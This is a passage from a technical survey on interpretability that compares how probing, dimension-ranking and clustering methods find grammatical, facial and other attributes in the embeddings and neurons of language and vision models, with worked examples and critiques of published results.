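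Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use a still simpler ranking that needs no probe. They average the embeddings for each value of the attribute and rank dimensions by how far apart the averages are. For an attribute with more than two values, they add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. In the four-dimensional example, the scores are 2, 2, 1.6 and 0, so the two copies rank highest and dimension 4 ranks last. Because the method scores each dimension separately, it cannot detect when dimensions repeat each other or work together. It also favours dimensions whose values vary a lot, unless the researcher rescales them first.

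### A probe that needs training only once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made greedy search affordable with a probe that they could fit once and then apply to any set of dimensions. For each value *v* of the attribute, such as past tense, they describe the embeddings by a multidimensional bell curve. It has a list of averages *m*ᵥ and a covariance matrix *S*ᵥ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair varies together. If P(*v*) is how common the value is and N is the height of the curve at the embedding *h*, then

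P(*v* | *h*) = P(*v*) · N(*h*; *m*ᵥ, *S*ᵥ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all values).

When embeddings follow a multidimensional bell curve, any subset of their dimensions also follows a bell curve, with the same averages and covariances. One can therefore get the probe for dimensions 1 and 3 of a four-dimensional embedding without retraining, by keeping the averages for those two dimensions and the four entries in rows and columns 1 and 3 of the covariance matrix.

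Greedy search with this probe handles correlated dimensions well because the matrix records how dimensions vary together. A near-copy of a dimension already in the set adds almost nothing to the score, so the search skips it. Dimension 4 becomes valuable once the set contains dimension 1.

One drawback is that the probe must estimate many covariances from little data. A 768-dimensional covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, while some attribute values had as few as 100 different words. The researchers therefore combined the data with a prior, a mild starting assumption that keeps the matrix usable. Another drawback is that the probe assumes the dimensions follow bell curves, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence when they don't.

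Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose dimensions by the probability that the probe gave to the correct values, and mainly reported normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the probe removes. If an attribute has two equally common values, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the probe always gives the correct value a probability of 0.8, −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits remain and the score is 0.68. A probe scores 0 if its probabilities always match how common each value is overall, and it can score below 0 if it gives wrong values high probabilities.

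### Ten dimensions in fastText, 35 in BERT

In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this method to make the first broad comparison of how concentrated grammatical attributes are, covering 36 languages and two models. FastText gives each word one fixed vector of 300 dimensions, while multilingual BERT produces vectors of 768 dimensions that also depend on the sentence. On average, about 10 dimensions were enough for an attribute in fastText (3% of the embedding) and about 35 in BERT (5%).

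With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, about twice as much as BERT, but with 50 the gap was only 0.053. For the Indic languages, however, BERT was already more concentrated than fastText with two dimensions. With 50, BERT also encoded animacy, gender and number better than fastText did.

The Latin results show why the researchers preferred mutual information to accuracy. Averaged over Latin's attributes, both models' accuracy was slightly above the 65% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common value, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

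The average curve flattens at roughly 35 dimensions, and part of the flattening may come from the probe. The probe's estimates often started to fall as the set of dimensions grew, although extra dimensions can never reduce the true information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore plotted the best score so far, which levels off whether the remaining dimensions add no information or the probe can't use what they add.

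*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) showed that the Gaussian probe can fail badly on large sets of dimensions. On random sets from BERT, its average score was −0.15 for ten dimensions, −3.97 for 100 and −1,067 for all 768. Some extreme failures dominate these averages, but the trend means that researchers cannot use the probe to determine what a large set encodes.

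Their alternative also uses one probe for every set, but doesn't assume bell curves. Ideally they would average its predictions over all possible sets of dimensions, but there are 2⁷⁶⁸ of them, so they approximate the average by sampling. At each training step they draw five sets, replace the dimensions outside each set with zeros, and adjust one shared list of weights. In one version, each dimension has its own learned probability of being in the set. In the other, which usually did better on small sets, they draw a size at random and then a set of that size. Dalvi and colleagues' probe is the special case in which every step uses all the dimensions.

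Sharing weights makes a probe worse when dimensions are correlated, because no single list of weights suits every set. In the four-dimensional example, a copy should have a weight of 1 if the other copy is missing but 0.5 if it is present, and dimension 4 helps only if a copy is also in the set. Stańczak and colleagues measured this effect for six attributes, each in a different language, by comparing the shared probe with one retrained for each set. The table gives the mutual information for random sets, using the version of the shared probe that draws a size first.

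| Dimensions | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probe | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Retrained for each set | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

At 50 dimensions the shared probe recovers only about three fifths of what a retrained probe does, so it will tend to overestimate how many dimensions an attribute needs. The second row also shows that BERT spreads this information widely, since a random 100 dimensions, about an eighth of the embedding, give almost two thirds of the full score. This is compatible with 35 well-chosen dimensions being enough, because the remaining dimensions can still hold a lot of weaker or repeated information.

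Stańczak and colleagues also found that the curves for gender rose more slowly in Russian and Polish, which have three genders in the data, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. So some of the apparent spread comes from the number of values that must be distinguished.

### One neuron against several

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *k*-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most *k* nonzero weights. They probed neurons inside seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 attributes ranging from verb tense to programming language. In every case they selected *k* neurons, then trained a new probe on those alone.

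The score was F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The table gives averages over models and attributes, using the best layer each time.

| How they chose the neurons | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
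| Mutual information of each neuron | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

On average, the best single neuron accounts for most of the performance, and adding seven more raises the score by only about 0.06 to 0.09. The L1 weights rank last of the four real methods at *k* = 1 and first at *k* = 8. This fits the argument about copies, since methods that score neurons separately find the best one but then also select others that repeat its information.

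The search in the last row can in principle prove that no better set exists, but it often hit its one-minute limit and considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means. This preselection would have excluded a neuron like dimension 4 in the example, which is useful only for cancelling another neuron's noise.

For some attributes, no small set of neurons was enough. Probes that told true factual statements from false ones kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that this large probe was picking up signs of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself. Larger models used fewer neurons for some attributes, such as programming languages, but hardly differed from smaller ones for parts of speech.

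Three neurons can be clearly better than one for either of two reasons. In one model, each of three neurons responds to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. A model might instead recognise a living female footballer by combining one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". Both attributes need three neurons, and the curve against *k* looks the same for both, but only the first involves neurons that each encode several unrelated features.

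A sparse probe also leaves out neurons that repeat information from those it has already selected. To find all the relevant neurons, Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the ones found so far and searching again. This would also show how many separate sets of neurons are sufficient on their own.

Earlier work on image networks found a similar result, though single units were less useful there. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, could detect 1,189 concepts such as colours, materials, objects and scenes. A filter is a unit that responds to a pattern wherever it appears in an image. A learned combination of filters identified whether an image contained a concept at least as well as the best single filter did for 88% to 90% of concepts in four of the five layers tested, and for 85% in the other.

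The rest were mostly cases of overfitting. In the last of these layers, a single filter outperformed the combination of 256 filters for 133 concepts, and 103 of those had at most 20 positive training examples. With so few examples, the combination can fit chance details of the training images that a single filter cannot.

Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the filters with the largest weights and trained new classifiers. Performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, and by about 15 for scenes. But when the task was to mark which pixels belonged to a concept, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. How many dimensions are enough therefore depends on the task as well as the concept.

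### A good ranking or a good probe?

Most of these studies judge a ranking by the accuracy of a probe, often the same kind that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They compared seven rankings on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. Three rankings were based on linear-probe weights, the Gaussian probe and differences in means, three were the reverse of these, and one was random.

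Almost half of the combinations behaved as expected, with top-ranked dimensions beating random ones and random ones beating bottom-ranked ones. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of dimensions. Sometimes a Gaussian probe using random or even bottom-ranked dimensions beat a linear probe using the top of its own ranking. In other cases the opposite happened, because the bell curves fitted the data badly and the Gaussian probe fell below the majority baseline.

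When the probe was held constant, the top-ranked dimensions usually did better than random ones, so the rankings were still informative. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking on small sets of dimensions and with its own ranking on large sets. A fair comparison of two rankings must therefore use the same probe for both, and preferably be repeated with other probes.

Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.80 on the control task has a selectivity of 0.15. One that scores 0.92 and 0.60 has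 a selectivity of 0.32 and is better evidence that the embedding encodes grammar. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination. Memorisation was a particular problem for part of speech, because many of its classes consist of a few very frequent words, such as pronouns.

Antverg and Belinkov also compared the top 100 dimensions for the same attribute in different languages. When they ranked dimensions by difference in means, the lists for number in Spanish and French shared 70 dimensions in the model's seventh layer. Two random sets of 100 from the model's 768 dimensions would share about 13 (100 × 100/768). This suggests that BERT encodes number in largely the same dimensions in both languages, and Stańczak and colleagues, using their own method, found significant overlap for number among five languages. But 13 is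 the right baseline only if every dimension is equally likely to be chosen. Ranking by difference in means favours dimensions with a large spread, so some of the 70 might also appear in the lists for unrelated attributes.

The Gaussian ranking rarely agreed across languages, but the languages may still use the same dimensions. When many dimensions are nearly interchangeable, small differences in the data can decide which ones greedy search picks, and each choice affects the next. Which dimensions are selected is then much less reliable than how many are selected. Antverg and Belinkov also asked whether the model uses the dimensions that probes select, and found that the best sets for probing were often not the best for changing the model's output.

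### Current language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that small sets of dimensions are enough in much larger models, though the other dimensions also hold plenty of information. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. They made ungrammatical training examples by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in about 50,000 ordinary sentences, and tested the probes on sentences from linguistic benchmarks. To select dimensions, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector and increased an L1 penalty until only a chosen share of the weights remained. They then trained a new probe with an L2 penalty on the selected dimensions.

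Even with 0.01% of the dimensions, or about ten, the probes worked well. Random sets of the same size also carried some signal, but the selected sets did better, and their advantage was greatest when the sets were smallest. Information about grammaticality is therefore widely available in these models, but some dimensions carry much more of it than others. Searching all layers at once makes a good set of ten easier to find, so the result does not show that any single layer has ten such dimensions.

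Hallucination gives a clearer example of how an L1 probe can mislead. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that usually fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict whether a language model is hallucinating. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that such small sets predict hallucination well, but finds that the L1 penalty picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, so there is nothing special about the particular neurons it picks. Some of them also changed with the type of question, and none was picked for all three question-answering datasets.

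Other researchers apply the same tests after rewriting a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that turns them into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. The list is designed to give each concept its own entry, but in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), one entry was often not enough to identify a concept. The performance of *k*-sparse probes levelled off at around ten entries for both Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B.

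*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test for speaking styles. The researchers averaged the probe weights over the cross-validation rounds, kept the top *k* entries and repeated the cross-validation on those entries. Each test example had therefore already helped to choose the entries, which can inflate the scores of small sets. Choosing the entries in each round using only that round's training data would avoid this.

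*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the signal for whether a model's answer is correct is two- to eight-dimensional in 11 models. Here, a dimension is a direction fitted to the labels, which may combine every coordinate in the embedding, rather than a single stored coordinate. For GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. The paper takes such declines as evidence that the extra directions carry no information about correctness. They could instead carry a little information that the probe cannot learn to use from the available labels, as happened with Fong and Vedaldi's rarer concepts.

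Small sets of neurons can also affect a model's output. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. But they selected the neurons by their effect on the output, so 100 is not an estimate of how many a probe would need to read the attribute.

### Summarising a profile in one number

To compare many attributes or models, researchers often reduce a curve or a per-dimension profile to a single score. Four common choices are:

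- **The *k* for 90% of full performance.** This is the size of the smallest set that gets 90% of the way from chance to the score of the whole embedding. Measuring from chance matters. If the full accuracy were 55% for a balanced yes/no attribute, 90% of it would be 49.5%, which a coin toss would beat.
- **The participation ratio.** This is the square of the sum of the scores, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one dimension has the whole score and *D* if *D* dimensions share it equally.
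- **The Gini coefficient.** Economists use it to measure inequality of income. It is the average difference between two scores, over all pairs, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 for equal scores and close to 1 when one dimension has everything.
- **Completeness.** This comes from research on disentanglement, which aims to train models whose dimensions each represent one property. Divide each score by the total to get shares *p*, compute the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, and take 1 − *H*/log *D*. The result is 1 for a single dimension and 0 for an even spread.

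The following three profiles show how these measures can disagree. Each has 100 independent dimensions that together classify 97.7% of inputs correctly. In the concentrated profile, ten dimensions contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. In the even profile, all 100 contribute equally. In the third profile, one dimension contributes half and the other 99 share the other half. A dimension's score is the squared separation between the classes along that dimension, because squared separations add up when dimensions are independent.

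| | Concentrated | Even | One strong, 99 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* for 80% | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| *k* for 90% | 6 | 55 | 10 |
| *k* for 99% | 10 | 93 | 85 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |

The even profile is the most distributed by every measure, but which of the others is more localised depends on the measure. By the participation ratio, the last profile is more localised, because squaring the scores makes its strong dimension dominate. By the Gini coefficient and completeness, the concentrated profile is more localised, because these measures are also sensitive to the last profile's 99 weak contributions. By *k*, either can be more localised, depending on the threshold. An attribute with the last profile is easy to detect from a single dimension but hard to read perfectly from a small set, and no single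 number captures both facts.

The three scores computed from the profile also don't account for duplicate dimensions. If the ten good dimensions in the concentrated profile were identical, the scores would stay the same, but one dimension would be enough at every threshold.

The profile scores also depend on the values used to compute them. The ten good dimensions have an AUC of 0.81 each and the other 90 have 0.5. The participation ratio of these raw values is 97, which makes the attribute look almost perfectly spread out. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each AUC first gives the correct answer of 10.

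Entropy can also measure how well a model's dimensions match people's categories. In *Context Embedding Networks* (Kim, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2017), crowd workers sorted photographs of celebrities by gender, expression, skin colour or gaze, and a model learned a four-dimensional embedding from their groupings. For each attribute, Kim and colleagues counted how often the model assigned a grouping to each dimension, and took the entropy of those shares. Low entropy means that most of the attribute's groupings went to one dimension. A middling score is still compatible with a close match. If 85% of the groupings by gender went to one dimension and 5% to each of the others, completeness (one minus the normalised entropy) would be only 0.58.

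## Clustering the inputs and clustering the dimensions

Unlike probing, clustering does not need labelled attributes from the start. Researchers group the data first and then compare the groups with known attributes. A set of embeddings is a table with one row per input and one column per dimension. Clustering the rows shows which inputs a model places close together, and clustering the columns shows which dimensions vary together.

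In the four-word embedding of "cat", "cats", "idea" and "ideas", dimension 3 encodes whether a word is singular or plural, and the other three dimensions depend only on the noun. "Cat" is 2 away from "cats" but only 1.63 away from "idea", so clustering the words into the two tightest groups separates the singular words from the plural ones. Clustering the dimensions puts 1, 2 and 4 in one group because they change together, and leaves out dimension 3, which changes independently of them.

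### Grouping inputs with k-means

The most common method for inputs is k-means:

1. Choose the number of clusters, *k*, and pick *k* inputs at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every input to its nearest centre, using ordinary (Euclidean) distance.
3. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input changes cluster.

The aim of k-means is to minimise the sum of squared distances from inputs to their centres. Dividing the four words by number gives a sum of 2.65, and dividing them by noun gives 4. But if the starting centres are "cat" and "idea", the procedure groups the words by noun and stops, because no single step improves on that division. Researchers therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest sum.

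Clusters have no names, so researchers have to match them with labels. With two clusters and a yes/no attribute, they can try both matchings and keep the better one, which raises the score expected by chance. If coin tosses assigned 100 inputs to two clusters and half the inputs had the attribute, the better matching would be right for 54% of them on average. With ten inputs, it would be right for 62%. When there are more clusters than labels, researchers often name each cluster after its most common label. Agreement then tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 100% when every input has its own cluster. Adjusted mutual information avoids this problem because it averages about 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones.

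K-means tends to group inputs by attributes that account for much of the distance between them. Suppose a proportion *p* of inputs have an attribute, and their average embedding is a distance *g* from the average of the rest. The attribute then contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*g*² to the total variance, and its share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance between two inputs. In the four-word embedding, number accounts for 60% of the variance and the choice of noun for 40%.

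### Faces sorted by skin tone, gender and age

Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study*, applied k-means to the 128-number face embeddings of a network that its developer had trained only to tell people apart. They tested gender, skin tone (dark or pale) and age (young or old). For each attribute, they chose 100 images by hand, 50 with each label, and ran k-means five times with two clusters. On average, the clusters matched the labels for 99.3% of images for gender, 99.3% for skin tone and 94.1% for age.

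When the images included both skin tones, however, the two clusters always separated dark skin from pale, so the researchers had to test gender and age on images of people with a single skin tone. They then put together 200 images with all three attributes balanced. Two clusters again divided the images by skin tone, four divided them by skin tone and gender, and eight divided them by age as well. The clustering was least accurate for age, at 91.0% for young faces and 83.2% for old ones.

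Furlong and colleagues call this a hierarchy of attributes in the embedding. It ranks attributes by distance, which need not match how well a probe could read them. For example, three unrelated, balanced attributes with gaps of 6, 4 and 2 contribute 9, 4 and 1 to the variance, so they appear in that order as the number of clusters grows. A probe could still read the third attribute perfectly if other factors cause very little variation along its direction.

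Hand-picking the images makes the agreement higher than it would be for ordinary photographs. An attribute contributes 0.25*g*² to the variance if half the inputs have it, but only 0.0475*g*², about a fifth as much, if 5% do. Choosing clear examples of "young" and "old" also widens the gap by leaving out people in between. For gender and age, using a single skin tone removed the strongest competing attribute.

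The five runs used the same images with new starting centres, so they do not show how well the result would hold for other people. Even one error in 100 independent images would be compatible with a true error rate of around 5%. Furlong and colleagues had first tried Chinese whispers, an algorithm that chooses its own number of clusters, but dropped it because it did not perform well. K-means may therefore be imposing the division into two clusters on the faces.

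A larger test in the same study included less clear-cut cases. The researchers chose 1,000 celebrities, 125 for each combination of the three attributes, and used 70% of them to find cluster centres. They kept the centres that agreed best with the labels and assigned the other 30% of the celebrities to the nearest centre. Accuracy for dark skin fell substantially. The researchers blame the drop on the share of people with mixed skin tone in the "dark" class, which was 32% in the test set and 19% in the training set.

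They also clustered photographs of one person at a time. With ten photographs per test, the clusters matched the presence of a beard in 95.8% of cases and of thick-framed glasses in 97.2%, but of thin-framed glasses in only 75.3%. Results for emotions were erratic. Three tests of happy against neutral faces scored 75%, 44% and 100%. The test that scored 100% used four photographs, which can be divided into two groups in only seven ways, so chance could easily produce that score.

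In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) tested 40 attributes in five face models, using photographs of 1,965 celebrities and without choosing clear examples by hand. For each attribute, they compared the distances between people who share a value, such as two bald people, with the distances between people who differ. These distances differed for a large majority of attributes. The most influential attributes were mostly ones that stay the same across photographs of one person, such as sex, rather than ones that vary, such as smiling. This fits Furlong and colleagues' success with gender and failure with emotions.

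Leroy and colleagues also conclude that no attribute forms distinct clusters as identity does. Their evidence is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was well below 1 for every attribute. The statistic is 0 if two sets of distances have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. But it can be low even when clusters are distinct. The invented 768-dimensional embeddings A and B each separate two classes almost perfectly, but if the classes are equal in size, the statistic is only about 0.33 because other sources of variation add so much to every distance. Low values therefore show that an attribute accounts for a small part of the distance between faces, but they do not rule out clusters.

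*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) describes another face network, whose embeddings fall roughly into two clusters by gender rather than skin tone. Each person's embeddings divide further by lighting. The dominant attribute depends on the images as well as the network, since an attribute that hardly varies in a dataset cannot divide it.

### Why rotation leaves the clusters unchanged

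K-means cannot tell a localised attribute from a distributed one, because rotating the axes leaves its clusters the same. Write the rotation as a matrix *R*, for which *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix. For any two embeddings *x* and *y*,

‖*Rx* − *Ry*‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*R*ᵀ*R*(*x* − *y*) = ‖*x* − *y*‖².

Rotating the inputs keeps every distance between them the same. The average of the rotated inputs in a cluster is also the rotated average, so each centre moves with its inputs, a property of k-means that *A Galois theorem for machine learning* (2024) also uses. Every possible division into clusters has the same sum of squared distances as before, so the best division doesn't change. If k-means starts from the same inputs, it also goes through the same steps. More generally, *An Affine-Invariant Bayesian Cluster Process* (2016) points out that two sets of points have the same table of distances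 exactly when a shift combined with a rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

Suppose the average embeddings for the two values of an attribute differ by *g* on one axis and not at all on the others. A rotation can turn this into a difference of *g*/√*d* on each of *d* axes. The squared distance between the averages is still *d* × *g*²/*d* = *g*². If *g* is 6 and *d* is 144, one gap of 6 becomes 144 gaps of 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, k-means gives identical clusters in both cases, but the best single dimension classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly in the first case and 60% in the second.

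This invariance disappears if the researcher first rescales each dimension to the same spread. With 16 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and a balanced attribute with a total gap of 4, the attribute accounts for 20% of the variance whether the gap lies on one axis or is spread evenly over all 16. After rescaling, its share stays at 20% if the gap is spread out but falls to 5% if it lies on one axis, because rescaling shrinks the dimension that varies most. A localised attribute can therefore be harder to find after rescaling, even though a single dimension is enough to read it.

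An embedding can also encode an attribute without forming clusters for it. In Parde and colleagues' face network, a classifier could predict gender accurately, although gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the average dimension. K-means would be unlikely to divide those images by gender. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses trained classifiers to test whether face embeddings reveal gender and ethnicity, taking the most successful of four types.

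Clusters of text embeddings are also sensitive to some properties of a text and not others. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found that reordering a text's sentences noticeably affected which cluster it belonged to, while removing all its articles had little effect. The embeddings might still record whether articles are missing, but with too little effect on distance to move a text to another cluster.

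### Grouping dimensions that behave alike

Clustering dimensions takes more decisions than clustering inputs, starting with how to describe each dimension. One option is to list its values for every input, which groups dimensions that carry the same information, even if that information is unlabelled. The other is to list its scores for a set of attributes, one from each attribute's per-dimension profile. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes each unit of a model trained on brain recordings by a 5 × 8 table of responses to moving stripes, with one row per flicker speed and one column per orientation.

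The next decision is how to measure similarity. Researchers usually ignore the sign of the correlation *r* between two dimensions and define their distance as 1 − |*r*|. In the four-word embedding, *r* is −1 for dimensions 1 and 2 and 1 for dimensions 1 and 4, so the distance is 0 for both pairs. The two dimensions in each pair carry identical information, since a probe can reverse a dimension by giving it a negative weight. Dimension 3 is at distance 1 from each of the others. The direction of a score doesn't matter either, so the relevant number for an AUC is its distance from 0.5.

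Hierarchical clustering then starts with every dimension in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The linkage determines how the distance between groups is measured. Single linkage uses the nearest pair of members, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Suppose two dimensions store unrelated properties *u* and *v*, and a third stores (*u* + *v*)/√2. The third has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. If merging stops at a distance of 0.5, single linkage puts all three in one group. Average and complete linkage pair the mixed dimension with only one of the others, and which one depends on small random variations in the data. Neither result is satisfactory, because the mixed dimension belongs with both of the others.

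The researcher must also choose the number of groups, either directly or by setting a distance at which to stop merging. The gap statistic helps by comparing how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in data with no structure. Finally, the researcher can check the groups by drawing random halves of the inputs, repeating the clustering on each, and counting how often each pair of dimensions falls in the same group. As with training and test sets, inputs that belong together should stay in the same half. In the example with *u* and *v*, the mixed dimension would be grouped with different dimensions in different halves.

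Unlike k-means on the inputs, clustering the dimensions can distinguish some localised codes from distributed ones. In embedding B, if half the inputs have the attribute, any two of the ten informative dimensions have a correlation of 0.63, so they form a clear group. In embedding A, which spreads the same information evenly across all 768 dimensions, the correlation between any two is only 0.02. With 1,000 inputs, chance alone would give some pairs a correlation of nearly 0.15, so no group would stand out.

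### Redundant neurons in BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used this method on BERT and XLNet, two early transformer language models. Counting the input layer, each model has 13 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,984 neurons in all. They recorded every neuron's values on about 44,000 words of text and clustered the neurons by 1 − |*r*| with average linkage. They then kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons.

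Dalvi and colleagues removed 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy on a range of language tasks. They call the removed neurons redundant, but few of these can be close copies. They obtained the percentages by merging groups of neurons up to a distance of 0.7, which allows an average correlation as low as 0.3. Two neurons with that correlation share only 9% of their variance.

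The result shows that about 1,500 of BERT's neurons are enough for these tasks, but it is less clear whether clustering was needed to find them. A random 1,500 neurons, almost as many as two layers contain, might do nearly as well, since Stańczak and colleagues found that random sets of BERT's dimensions held much of the grammatical information they tested for.

With a stricter distance of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. Some of this similarity arises because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, dimension by dimension, so the same dimension tends to have similar values in neighbouring layers. These copies across layers are weak evidence about whether one layer's embedding contains duplicates.

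Dalvi and colleagues also used the groups to select neurons better. Copies distort rankings by probe weight, and keeping only one neuron from each group before ranking reduces this distortion. For parts of speech in BERT, they kept the three lowest layers, with 2,304 neurons, then clustered and ranked these to select 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% with all 9,984 neurons to 93.9% with the 300.

Clustering dimensions by their correlations misses some kinds of redundancy. The dimensions of Parde and colleagues' face network can replace each other although they are nearly uncorrelated, so clustering would find no groups among them.

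### Functional groups in later models

More recent studies look for groups of neurons that share a function. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a set of text samples into matching groups, so that each group of neurons would be highly active on its own group of samples. They first rescaled each neuron's values so that neurons with large values would not dominate. Their algorithm then moved one neuron or sample at a time to the group that most improved a score, which rewarded high activity within groups and balanced group sizes.

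With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, one group was most active on programming and another on writing. With 20 groups, writing was divided among creative, formal and professional groups. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions in the model. But any method makes finer divisions when asked for more groups, so the splitting alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy. A better test used each group's average activity to predict the category of new samples. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups, a linear classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% when k-means was used to find the groups. Repeating the test with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of that accuracy depends on the grouping.

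Other studies group features, the entries that sparse autoencoders produce from a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same 256-token blocks of text. When they split the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English.

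Li and colleagues compared five measures of co-occurrence, and the choice matters for features that are rarely active. Two unrelated features that are each active in 1% of blocks will agree in 98% of blocks, because both are usually inactive, so a measure that counts agreements gives them a high similarity score. Their phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to yes/no data, is 0. Phi also gave the best match between the groups and the directions that the features represent in the model's activations.

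To test that match, the researchers shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups and, separately, replaced the features' directions with random ones. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these controls. This rules out chance but does not measure how strong the match is, because with thousands of features even a weak match is many standard deviations above chance.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead uses mutual information, which treats positive and negative relationships alike. It links the 1% of feature pairs with the highest values and finds 814 densely linked groups of at least four features. This rule would produce links even if all the features were unrelated, because some pairs always make up the top 1%.

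*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates candidate numbers of groups using the gap statistic and a language model's ratings of how well descriptions fit the groups. It also repeats the analysis with 16 combinations of settings. If the ratings help determine the number of groups, good descriptions of the final groups are not independent evidence that the groups are real.

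### False groups and how to catch them

K-means returns *k* clusters whether or not the data contain any. Applied with *k* = 2 to values that follow a single bell curve, it cuts the curve at the middle and reduces the variance within clusters by 64%. There is only one group, but the reduction looks like a good fit. For a fairer comparison, researchers can generate structureless data with the same overall spread and cluster it in the same way. Algorithms that can leave points ungrouped, such as HDBSCAN, also help, but their results depend on the input. *Beyond Black Boxes* first compresses its response tables to two dimensions with UMAP, a method for mapping complex data that can distort distances, and then runs HDBSCAN on the map. Any clusters found on the map should also be visible in the original distances.

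Differences in scale between dimensions can also produce clusters. If 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 50, that one accounts for 77% of the average squared distance between inputs, and k-means will divide the inputs mainly by its value. Clustering the inputs again without the largest dimensions, or after rescaling, shows whether the groups depend on these differences. Correlations between dimensions do not have this problem because they are unaffected by scale.

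A harder problem is that dimensions can vary together because the attributes they encode occur together in the data. Dimensions 1, 2 and 4 of the four-word embedding are perfectly correlated, but one might encode whether a noun names something alive, another whether it names something abstract, and the third the length of the word. Comparing only "cat" and "idea" can't show whether the dimensions encode different properties. Adding nouns such as "stone" and "goldfish" would separate these properties. In Li and colleagues' groups, features for brackets and for error messages may be grouped together only because both occur in code.

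*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) grouped a self-driving model's sparse-autoencoder features that tended to be active in the same traffic scenes. It linked every pair of features with a correlation above a threshold and treated each connected set as a group, which is equivalent to single-linkage clustering. A threshold of 0.20 joined 238 of the 258 features into one group, 0.35 gave four groups and 0.40 gave six. A second method, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same four groups.

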